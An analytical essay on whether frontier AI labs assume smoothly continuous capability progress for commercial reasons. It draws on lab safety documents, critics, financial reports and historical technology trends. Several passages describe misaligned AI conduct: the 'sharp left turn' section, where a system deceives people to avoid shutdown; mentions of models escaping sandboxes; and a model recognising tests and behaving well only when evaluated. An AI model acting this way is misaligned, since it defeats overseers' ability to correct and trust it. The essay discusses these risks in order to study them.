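# Commercial incentives as an explanation for AI labs' assumption of continuous progress

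## What the labs assume about continuous progress

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respectively, are called frontier labs because they train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. All three expect AI to match or surpass humans at most cognitive tasks, a level known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and all three publish plans for getting there safely. Those plans rely on the continuity premise, the assumption that general AI capabilities rise without large jumps relative to the computation, data and research effort that go into making a model. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be very fast. If the premise is true, today's model is similar enough to the next one that a lab can use it to learn how to make the next one safe.

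Critics find the assumption of continuous progress suspiciously convenient, because a lab that accepts it can keep training and selling larger models and describe the sales as part of its safety work. According to the commercial explanation, the labs hold the assumption because it permits scaling and product releases, and the evidence for it is secondary. Judging this explanation requires looking carefully at what each lab has assumed, because the three versions differ.

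Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a misaligned system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get already occupied seats.

### Google DeepMind: no large jumps relative to inputs

Google DeepMind gives the most careful statement of the premise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it "approximate continuity". They expect general capabilities to "scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, based on historical base rates and benchmark trends. They mean to rule out something like a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. After such a step, they write, developers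 would very likely find that they had failed to foresee some major problem.

Shah and colleagues assume only approximate continuity, so they accept sudden improvements under three conditions. A model must not jump from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it, because the harms that worry them involve complex plans, which need reliable performance. Surprises must be rare enough for a lab to deal with them at reasonable expense. And a sudden gain must stay within a narrow skill, because the model's other skills will then usually be too weak to finish a real task. The less predictable capabilities are, the wider and more costly the safety margins a lab needs, and at the extreme nobody could afford adequate protection. Shah and colleagues do not specify how many surprises would be too many, so people could disagree about whether a given year of progress met their conditions.

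They also limit the premise to the current way of building AI, in which developers scale up learning and search with ever more computation. They say they would have to reconsider the whole approach if a new paradigm replaced it. A radically different training technique within the current paradigm could also produce a jump, which they think is unlikely but do not rule out.

### Smooth in inputs, fast in months

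Shah and colleagues make no assumption about how fast capabilities rise in calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, producing more and better AI systems in a runaway feedback loop. That would break an assumption of continuous progress over calendar time, but an assumption of continuous progress relative to inputs could still hold, because automation increases research effort, which is itself an input.

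For example, suppose a lab triples its computing power each year and also triples the efficiency of its algorithms, so that its "effective" computation grows ninefold. (These figures come from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where they help define a doubled rate of progress.) Suppose each ninefold increase produces one step in capability, say from a model that can finish an hour's programming work to one that can finish a day's. The lab then advances one step a year. If AI systems take over much of the research and the pace doubles, effective computation grows 81-fold in a year, which is two steps. If the pace doubles again, it grows 6,561-fold in a year, and the lab advances one step every three months.

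The continuity premise holds when capability is plotted against effective computation, because each step is as high as the one before and requires the same ninefold increase. Progress over time, however, has become four times as fast. In a jump in DeepMind's sense, a single ninefold increase would produce four steps at once, with no models in between to test.

The premise leaves open whether safety work can keep up. In the example, a safety team that used to have a year with each model now has three months. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will have to do part of the safety work too, so that the labour going into safety grows along with the labour going into capabilities. This is a further assumption, and arguably a more demanding one, since the AI systems would have to be both good at safety work and trustworthy. Such acceleration is not a remote prospect, as Claude already writes more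 than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Counting research effort as an input therefore makes the premise easier to believe but less comforting than it first sounds, because even a runaway acceleration of AI research could satisfy it.

### OpenAI: the continuous world

OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), describes two possible worlds. In the discontinuous one, AI systems go from solving toy problems to changing the world at a single moment. Developers can only practise for that moment, by treating present systems with more caution than seems necessary. In the continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and a lab learns from its current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI used to hold the first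 view and now holds the second. It bases its practice of iterative deployment on this view, releasing successive models and using experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI concludes that in the continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI expects iterative deployment to expose forms of misuse that a laboratory might miss, give the public something valuable, and give society time to adapt. The last benefit depends on how fast capabilities advance in calendar time. DeepMind measures progress against inputs, whereas OpenAI writes of usefulness that has grown "steadily over the years". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), likewise argues that society must contend with each successive level of capability, and that this "requires time". In the example above, society would get three months per level. DeepMind's premise would still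 be true, but OpenAI would lose a good part of its case for iterative deployment.

OpenAI does attach caveats. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and says it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in secure settings, give it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. Altman adds that iterative deployment is not the only safety strategy, and expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems before going further.

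Altman also expects AI's emergent behaviours, those that nobody designed, to become harder to predict as the technology advances. This expectation is odd alongside the continuity premise but consistent with it, since overall ability can follow a trend even when particular behaviours are surprising. Altman plans to advance carefully and keep deploying iteratively. Shah and colleagues think poorer prediction makes wider safety margins necessary.

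### Anthropic: predictable scaling, unpredictable models

Anthropic is less explicit, and its early documents contain evidence both for and against an assumption of continuous progress. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), now mainly of historical interest, sets out the company's original reasoning. Several of the founders had earlier worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. These laws showed that developers could make AI smarter "in a predictable way" by making models larger and training them on more data. Anthropic estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 250 times more computation than its predecessor, GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used perhaps 50 times more than GPT-3. It expected about a thousandfold increase over the following five years, with large gains in ability as a result. This reasoning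 implies continuity in inputs, though the resulting change might or might not feel gradual to people living through it.

Yet Anthropic justifies training frontier models by arguing that large models differ in kind from small ones, "including sudden, unpredictable changes", so researchers cannot do all their safety work on small models. It adds that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. This argument is compatible with continuous progress if general ability rises smoothly while particular abilities and dangers appear without warning. The case for working at the frontier still depends on a mixture of smooth and sudden change, because a lab could study cheap models and extrapolate if everything changed smoothly, but could not apply what it learnt from one frontier model to the next if too little did.

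Anthropic also considered the possibility that alignment is impossible for systems broadly more capable than people. It warned that such a world could look like a safe one until very powerful AI existed. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in that world unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. OpenAI's contrast between two worlds does not really cover this case, in which progress is gradual but the reassuring evidence is still misleading.

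Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, comes closer to stating the premise outright in *The Checklist* (2024), which gives a personal view rather than company policy. Bowman divides the future into three periods: before AI can replace people in every job they can do remotely, while it is reaching that point, and after it is broadly superhuman. Bowman says this division assumes that risk and capability levels "track each other in a relatively predictable way". Bowman takes the list of safety goals more seriously than the division into periods, which suggests that the premise is a planning assumption more than a firm forecast.

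In the first period, the assumption lets a lab test a model for dangerous abilities with a margin built in and, if the model passes, scale somewhat further before testing again. Bowman expects such margins to become unsustainable in the second period, when AI will be speeding up research and any nontrivial advance may call for a new evaluation. That period will probably arrive gradually, but it may "end abruptly" if automated research sets off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI.

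In its later documents, Anthropic still claims that capabilities grow continuously but is more doubtful about what follows for safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the company's chief executive, Amodei, describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities despite swings in public mood. Another essay by Amodei repeats that scaling laws predict growth in general capabilities from growth in computing power. But in the first essay Amodei also writes that AI may be only a year or two from building its own successors without human help. Amodei argues that hidden faults in training are especially likely to show as systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they can do, including deceiving people, then widens radically. Worse, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and a model that behaves well only when tested could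 pass them all.

Anthropic nonetheless reasons from one model to the next in its formal risk assessments. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins the assessment of sabotage by Anthropic's models with a claim about prior expectations, and the first item under that claim is experience with prior models.

### What the premise permits

The premise first lets the labs limit how much they must prepare for. Shah and colleagues plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, up to AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They say their approach does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable systems, and they leave novel risks from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to future work. Without continuity this would be reckless, since the next model might exceed anything they had planned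 for.

Shah and colleagues point out that some harms are so severe that developers cannot wait for them to occur before deciding how to prevent them. Continuity also eases this problem. If capabilities improve gradually, a lab can see a dangerous ability developing and prepare for it. For instance, it can strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model is able to copy itself out of them.

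OpenAI uses the assumption of continuous progress to argue that releasing models to the public makes later models safer. DeepMind makes a milder version of the argument, that a company may overlook an ability in its own model and the combined efforts of users will probably find it. Continuity alone does not justify release, because a lab could accept that it learns about each model from the one before and still do all of its learning in-house, or with a few hundred outside testers. The case for a mass-market product also requires that labs learn things from wide use that they would not learn from restricted use, and that the lessons are worth the added risk. This may well be right, at least for misuse, where millions of strangers are more inventive than any test team. It is also the step in the argument closest to the labs' revenue. For Anthropic, the corresponding step is from the need to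 study powerful models to the need to build them.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known scenario in which these permissions would fail is the sharp left turn, a hypothesised event in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly generalise across many domains while the training that made it safe does not. It was introduced by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Soares, argues mainly from human evolution. Natural selection worked on apes continuously and favoured only the spread of their genes, yet it produced a species whose abilities broke sharply from the previous trend. Humans build machines that fly higher and carry more than any animal, though selection never favoured skill at building rockets. They also did not adopt the spread of their genes as a goal once they could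 understand it, and invented condoms. Soares expects something similar in AI because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, which pulls a system towards general competence, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those its developers want. A system that had learnt to accept shutdown in the laboratory might later work out that shutdown would frustrate its goals, and deceive people to avoid it. It could do this without rewriting itself, if it had the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

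Soares reports the usual replies, which are that natural selection did not optimise intelligently, that humans may not stand so far above the evolutionary trend, or that culture gave humans an advantage nobody can gain twice. Soares declines to argue further there, and evolution is a single case, so the essay explains the worry better than it shows how likely the event is. Some people hold the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. Steven Byrnes reviews both positions in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and ends up mostly pessimistic. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own rather than under supervision.

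If a sharp left turn were likely, DeepMind could no longer justify its limit on what it must prepare for. The change would be both large and general, which Shah and colleagues say their approach cannot handle, and it could take a system beyond the range they plan for. Bowman's margins between tests would no longer be reliable either. OpenAI could no longer argue that releasing a model helps to align its successor, since the lessons would all come from systems before the turn. Those lessons might even do harm, because Soares expects models to score better and better on alignment tests before the turn, creating a false sense of security. OpenAI could still make the weaker argument that release teaches it about misuse and helps society adjust to current models. Anthropic would still have some reason to study frontier models, but each new one would bring it closer to the turn it was trying to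 understand.

The continuity premise contradicts only the first part of Soares's scenario, the jump in capabilities. Capabilities might rise smoothly relative to inputs, as DeepMind expects, and alignment might still fail at some point, for example when a system first becomes able to deceive its overseers reliably. Amodei's worry about the passage from below human level to above it is of this kind. In that case the premise would be true and DeepMind could still plan only a few scales ahead, but it could not infer from one model's good behavior that the next would also behave well.

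## The charge that commercial pressure produced the assumption

Several critics made the charge in March 2025, in response to OpenAI's statement that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment and now expects a series of improving systems. The fullest version is *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), from Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It belongs to a series that presents its authors' own views, not the institute's.

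Its author argues that OpenAI often makes decisions that would be dangerously misguided judged by its own earlier statements. On this account, the company needs to have changed its mind about something, but it cannot find a reasonable, consistent position that justifies those decisions. It has ended up in a "difficult PR corner", describing the arrival of AGI as gradual and manageable but also as the transformation of the entire world in a few years.

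Whether OpenAI's position is inconsistent, as alleged, depends on what "continuous" means. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when new observations fall on the trend they would have extrapolated from past data. OpenAI also expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's world than today's world does from that of the 1500s. The author finds this forecast reasonable but thinks it depends on AI improving AI, which is more than an extension of existing trends. If OpenAI instead means "slow and gradual", its forecast contradicts its assumption of continuous progress. Developers may also be able to predict a change without being able to manage it.

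That last point is sound, but the claim that no consistent position exists is too strong. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind hold a consistent position, which is that capabilities rise smoothly with inputs and that automated research may make the inputs grow explosively. The author also takes OpenAI to predict that centuries of change will fit into a few years, but OpenAI wrote that the transformation would start within a few years and did not say how long it would last. It is still fair to object that DeepMind's position does not justify everything OpenAI wants to justify, because society has time to adapt only if progress is slow enough in calendar time. OpenAI also does not explain why it changed its view, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because of evidence or convenience.

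The MIRI response compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty to old tobacco and oil advertisements. It also lists earlier admissions that OpenAI now leaves out. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI wrote that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". In 2025, it cited its finding that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in AI-written summaries as an example of a method that improves with capability. OpenAI had published that finding in June 2022, a year before the admission. The 2025 statement omits the admission more than it contradicts it, since OpenAI still says that using AI to align superintelligence is unproven. But the omission makes the statement look more like advocacy than a full account of what the company believes.

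### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI uses GPT-2 to illustrate its old view that AI progress would be discontinuous. It announced the language model in February 2019 and at first declined to release it in full. OpenAI attributes that decision to the "outsized caution" its old view called for, and presents iterative deployment as a principle it adopted later because it had come to see progress as continuous.

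Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and rejects this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying the release was "100% consistent" with today's iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said "none of it" rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

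OpenAI's announcements from 2019 mostly support him. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of possible malicious uses, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. It had made GPT-2 by scaling up the previous model more than tenfold, and it expected performance to keep improving with more computation and data. That expectation is already close to the continuity premise.

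OpenAI then released four versions of increasing size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest, with 124 million, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) states that releasing the models in stages allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as they grew. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. It said its research on credibility had made it more cautious. It also reported that automatic detectors of generated text had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, while a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

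By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to score the credibility of text from three of the models. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model, which it then did. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other developers had released larger models in the meantime. In its reasoning about credibility, OpenAI applied the continuity premise on a small scale, more than five years before it described the premise as a change of mind.

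The later account has some basis. OpenAI called its February decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected safety concerns to restrict publication more over time. In November it hoped the staged release would be a useful test case for developers of "future powerful models". So OpenAI was practising for systems more dangerous than GPT-2, but such practice is sensible whether the danger comes suddenly or gradually.

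Brundage worries about how OpenAI might use the revised history. He sees it as setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reads the episode similarly in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. In his account, people were demanding that OpenAI publish the full model at once, although nobody knew what it would do. It turned out to do "nothing", but the point of releasing in stages is to test that while the developer can still switch the model off. Both men support iterative deployment, though Mowshowitz does so only for current systems and with proper precautions. Brundage also praised most of OpenAI's statement.

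The dispute therefore partly supports the commercial explanation and partly weakens it. If Brundage is right, OpenAI misdescribed its past in a way that makes caution look outdated, as one would expect of a company that wants to release products. But his evidence shows that OpenAI was releasing models step by step in 2019, before it began selling developers access to its models in June 2020. Product revenue can hardly have produced the original practice, though it may have broadened it and sped it up.

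### Three versions of the charge

The charge that labs hold the assumption of continuous progress for commercial reasons could mean three things, each needing different evidence: that the labs do not believe it, that they believe it because it suits them, or that they believe it sincerely but would behave the same way without it.

To show that the labs do not believe the premise, a critic would need signs that they privately expect large jumps, such as internal forecasts or testimony from staff. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, comes close to this accusation when he tells Nolan that OpenAI's statement felt like "marketing" and was an excuse to release things without properly testing them first. The MIRI response calls OpenAI's language doublespeak, though its author presents the story of the PR corner as an impression. Neither offers evidence of a hidden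 belief. DeepMind's paper also sets out the conditions under which its safety plan would break down, which would be strange if DeepMind thought the premise false.

The commercial explanation, in the strict sense, is that the labs believe progress will be continuous because that belief suits them. Their sincerity would not refute this, since people can honestly hold beliefs that self-interest has helped to form. Testing the explanation requires comparing what the labs concluded with what impartial people would have concluded from the same evidence. Showing that the belief is profitable is not enough, though much of the criticism does little more than that.

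The charge that assuming continuous progress makes no difference is about what labs do, and OpenAI's history gives it some support. If OpenAI believed in 2019 that progress would be discontinuous, it still trained GPT-2 and published the full model within nine months. Its later change of view would then have affected how it released models, but it was scaling them both before and after. Anthropic also decided to build frontier models while taking seriously the possibility that alignment is impossible for systems broadly more capable than people.

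Labs also have an argument for continuing that doesn't depend on continuous progress. Shah and colleagues observe that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". A lab that lost its confidence in continuous progress could use this argument to justify keeping its training schedule. Where the assumption came from would then matter less than critics suppose, but the labs' safety would be more doubtful, because even strong evidence of sudden jumps in capability might not lead them to stop.

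### How much money depends on it

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than that year's infrastructure bill alone. Meeting all the commitments would take about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

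Anthropic can keep these promises only by growing a lot, and its growth has slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also returned to an operating loss. Its net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion. In early November it was preparing to list its shares on Nasdaq. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites media reports that it hoped to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Investors who buy at that valuation would be paying mostly for models that do not exist yet.

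OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter but remains far from profitable, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion even though revenue grew by around 50% in three months. OpenAI therefore spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned. These figures are less firm than Anthropic's, which come from a securities filing. *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) traces the revenue figure to Bloomberg and calculates the loss from adjusted margins in the *Wall Street Journal*.

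For companies in this position, a long pause to study an unexpected jump would be extremely expensive, because they would still have to pay for computing. That gives them a strong reason to hope that no such pause will be necessary. But it doesn't give them a simple reason to predict modest progress, since investors might be delighted by a sudden leap in what a model can do, and Marcus in fact accuses OpenAI of hyping AGI. The most profitable belief is that capabilities will rise enough to repay the spending and, as the continuity premise holds, that they will rise in steps a company can handle safely while it keeps selling.

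Unlike the other two labs, Google DeepMind has a parent company that was highly profitable long before it sold access to a chatbot. If financial strain were the main cause of the premise, DeepMind should rely on the premise less than the other labs do. Instead, it states the premise more explicitly than either of them, though with more conditions. Fear of bankruptcy therefore poorly explains DeepMind's views, although competition for users and researchers could still influence them.

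### From money to belief

Money could affect what the labs say about progress in several ways, some of which do not require anyone to reason badly.

The most familiar mechanism is motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In one of her experiments, participants read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, whom the disease did not threaten, and the difference among women appeared only when the article described the disease as serious. Since everyone had read the same text, the most likely explanation is that the women with something to lose judged it more strictly.

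Kunda also found that people believe what they want to believe only if they can find a justification that looks reasonable to them. In another experiment, participants who learned that extraversion leads to success rated themselves as more extraverted, but the introverts among them still described themselves as introverts. By analogy, a lab researcher could not decide that progress is smooth despite obvious jumps, but might accept a smooth trend line after a quick look and spend a week searching for the flaw in a result that breaks it. The bias should be greatest where standards are loose, as in DeepMind's condition that surprises be "not too frequent", which gives no number.

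If commercial pressure produced the assumption mainly through motivated reasoning, a person's confidence in continuous progress should rise and fall with their stake, and weaken after they leave the company. Brundage does not fit this pattern well. He left OpenAI in October 2024, and five months later he was still defending iterative deployment while attacking the company's account of it. One person cannot settle the matter, but a critic who blames motivated reasoning needs examples of former employees who changed their minds about continuity itself.

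Companies can also come to hold convenient beliefs through selection, without anyone changing their mind. People who expect the next model to be safe enough will apply to a lab and stay there, while people who fear it will go elsewhere, so the average opinion inside the lab shifts. If this is the explanation, people who left should have disagreed with the company before leaving and should still disagree afterwards.

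Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI far more capable than people. He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About six people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had never given it the 20% of the company's computing power it had been promised. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left. Nolan reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had once worked on these long-term risks were gone. When Brundage left, he complained that OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024).

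This is good evidence that OpenAI was losing people who wanted it to put safety first, but much weaker evidence that it was losing people who expected sudden jumps in AI capabilities. Leike's complaint was about priorities. His research plan was to automate alignment research, which works best if AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to trust, so he had at least as much reason to favor gradual progress as OpenAI's sales staff did. Similarly, the former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic left and built a lab whose chief executive still describes a smooth increase in capabilities.

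A different kind of selection works on whole firms. If a lab's leaders had concluded in 2020 that the next large model might be too big a leap, and had stopped, the lab would not count as a frontier lab today and no one would ask for its view on continuity. Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI benefited from the opposite choice when its release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a surge of spending on AI, brought the company capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. He points out that these effects had little to do with whether progress is continuous, although OpenAI presents the release as a test of people's views on that question.

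If firms survive by scaling, the leading labs should all hold beliefs that permit scaling, even if their founders started from different ideas and everyone reasoned impartially. They need not all assume continuity, since another belief could also justify scaling. The three labs' documents roughly fit this pattern. OpenAI uses continuity to argue for releasing models, whereas Anthropic's original case for building frontier models relied partly on sudden, unpredictable changes in large models, and both companies went on to build them. Agreement among three frontier labs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters picked at random, because a lab that disagreed strongly enough would not have remained at the frontier.

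Finally, a company may make its decisions first and write documents to justify them later. The documents then reveal little about what its staff believe, and the official reasons should change after the decisions do, in ways that support them. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 fits this explanation best. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications" for actions that might not meet its past standards. He also pointed out that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he was not convinced that each new OpenAI system would differ so little from the last.

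A later case shows how readily OpenAI can interpret events as support for its view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks, which OpenAI staff had begun to use on a limited scale. The model failed in new ways, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is a fair conclusion, since limited use did expose the failures. But the tests developed before that use had missed them, which counts against relying on lessons from earlier systems. And because the use was internal, the lessons from it do little to support public release.

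OpenAI has said openly that its safety work and its business help each other. In a review of its first two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that basic safety research had significant benefits for "commercial utility". If both statements are true, OpenAI would have made them whether or not it wanted to justify itself, so its documents cannot be used to determine whether it had that motive.

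### The premise as a planning assumption

The labs might also assume continuous progress for a reason that has little to do with revenue. Planners have to take something as given, and safety researchers may adopt continuity as a planning assumption because it lets them get to work. Similarly, a town building a flood wall chooses a height based on the floods it can foresee, without claiming that a higher flood is impossible.

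Shah and colleagues reason this way about a related assumption, that developers will keep building AI by current methods. They find it plausible on the evidence, but they also adopt it "as a matter of pragmatism", since nobody can plan effectively to reduce risk without a basic model of how AI will develop. Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, they favour methods that a lab could apply quickly to its existing systems over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready in time. Assuming continuity also makes the task manageable, because it lets them prepare for the next several increases in scale and leave the rest for later. Bowman's division of the future into periods is another assumption made for convenience.

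University researchers with nothing to sell would face the same difficulty and might well make the same choice. If this explanation is right, the labs should state what would make them abandon the premise and watch for it. DeepMind largely does so. OpenAI fits the explanation less well, because it presents continuity as a view it has come to hold and concludes from it that deployment helps safety. A planning assumption can help researchers choose which problems to work on first, but it cannot support that conclusion, because adopting it does not make a release safe if the assumption turns out to be false.

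Either side can cite one sentence in DeepMind's paper as evidence. After making their point about safety margins, Shah and colleagues add that emergency efforts after each surprise would be too expensive as a general strategy. If progress were completely unpredictable, they write, it becomes "economically infeasible to adequately protect against possible increases in capability".

As a statement about planning, this is unremarkable and rather candid. No safety budget could cover every ability that a new model might suddenly have, and the paper admits that its approach would fail if the world were unpredictable enough. It offers separate evidence that large jumps are rare, rather than arguing that the world must be predictable because the alternative is unaffordable.

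A critic will notice the word "economically". Protection is too expensive only for a lab that intends to train the next model anyway. A lab can always stop and give up the revenue, and it would then need no safety margins against what that model might do. On this reading, the sentence shows how much the business depends on the premise, because if progress were unpredictable enough, a company could not both keep scaling and claim to be adequately safe. People in such a company have an obvious reason to want the premise to be true. Stopping would not protect anyone from a rival's model, as Shah and colleagues' remark about incautious developers implies, but that argument is about competition and does not depend on continuity.

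The two readings are compatible because they concern different decisions. Safety researchers inside a lab do not usually decide whether it will train another model. They take that as settled and ask how to make the model safe, and continuity is then almost the only assumption that lets them make a useful plan. Their assumption can therefore be reasonable even if the lab decided to train the model for commercial reasons.

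## The evidence the labs give for continuous progress

Google DeepMind has made the fullest public case for the continuity premise. Shah and colleagues, who published it in April 2025, argue that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, that broad measures of AI ability have risen smoothly with scale, that sudden gains on single tasks are uncommon and may partly reflect how researchers score them, and that the proposed mechanisms for a future jump are unlikely. They call this evidence "relatively robust" but note that no theory rules out jumps. Most of the evidence comes from studies published between 2020 and 2024, several of which support the premise less firmly than DeepMind's summary suggests.

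### Large jumps in other technologies

Shah and colleagues begin with the way large research efforts work. Thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into making AI more capable, and an effort that large divides into many smaller problems. If a system needs all of them solved, a breakthrough on one improves the system only until another problem limits it. If the solutions can substitute for each other, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad surprises tend to cancel out. Researchers also take the easiest improvements first, so a single idea that produces a very large improvement becomes harder to find.

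The more independent the surprises are, the more they cancel out. Suppose overall progress is the average of 100 equally variable contributions. If they are independent, the average varies a tenth as much as any one of them. If each pair has a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because some discoveries help with many problems at once, the average varies about half as much, and increasing the number of contributions to a thousand would barely reduce that. Shah and colleagues expect the contributions to be "at least partially decorrelated", which covers both cases. They also mention transformers, the design behind current language models, which followed a different scaling law from older networks called LSTMs. A discovery like that improves almost everything that depends on it.

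The main historical evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The investigation examined how often technology of any kind leaps ahead of its trend. The researchers gathered suggestions of sudden breakthroughs, found data for each, and calculated how many years ahead of trend it was. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, an invention that takes it to 800 today delivers 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years, called those of a hundred years or more "large", and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt.

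AI Impacts examined 38 trends for *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) and found a jump of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them. Twelve trends contained a jump that was both large and robust. All the large, robust jumps came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. The paper puts the average rate of such jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year, though they account for about 14% of all the progress in the data. These figures are something like an upper bound, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about four would prove large and robust. That is 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts examined.

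Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. The trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

Ten years is a long time in AI, however. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, so the models of early 2025 are about six years of progress ahead of it. If a single new model had made that jump, AI Impacts' method would not have recorded even a moderate discontinuity, yet no safety team could have prepared for it by studying GPT-2. A low rate of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak reassurance about the much smaller jumps that would matter.

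AI Impacts also measures jumps in years, whereas the continuity premise is about inputs. This probably favours DeepMind, because some historical jumps followed a jump in spending. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as effective as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had never been much more than twice as effective. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The bomb was therefore a smaller jump relative to effort than relative to time, though surely still a jump.

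DeepMind's claim is specifically about technologies that attract a lot of effort, and Grace lists it as an open question whether effort makes jumps rarer. Some indirect support comes from the 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22, and people often care less about a single feature than about how well the whole product works. But Grace also concluded that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. Shah and colleagues report only the conclusion that a jump in AI is relatively unlikely.

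### Broad ability and computing power

For AI itself, Shah and colleagues rely mainly on three studies from 2024 that tried to use the results of weaker models to predict how well stronger ones would do.

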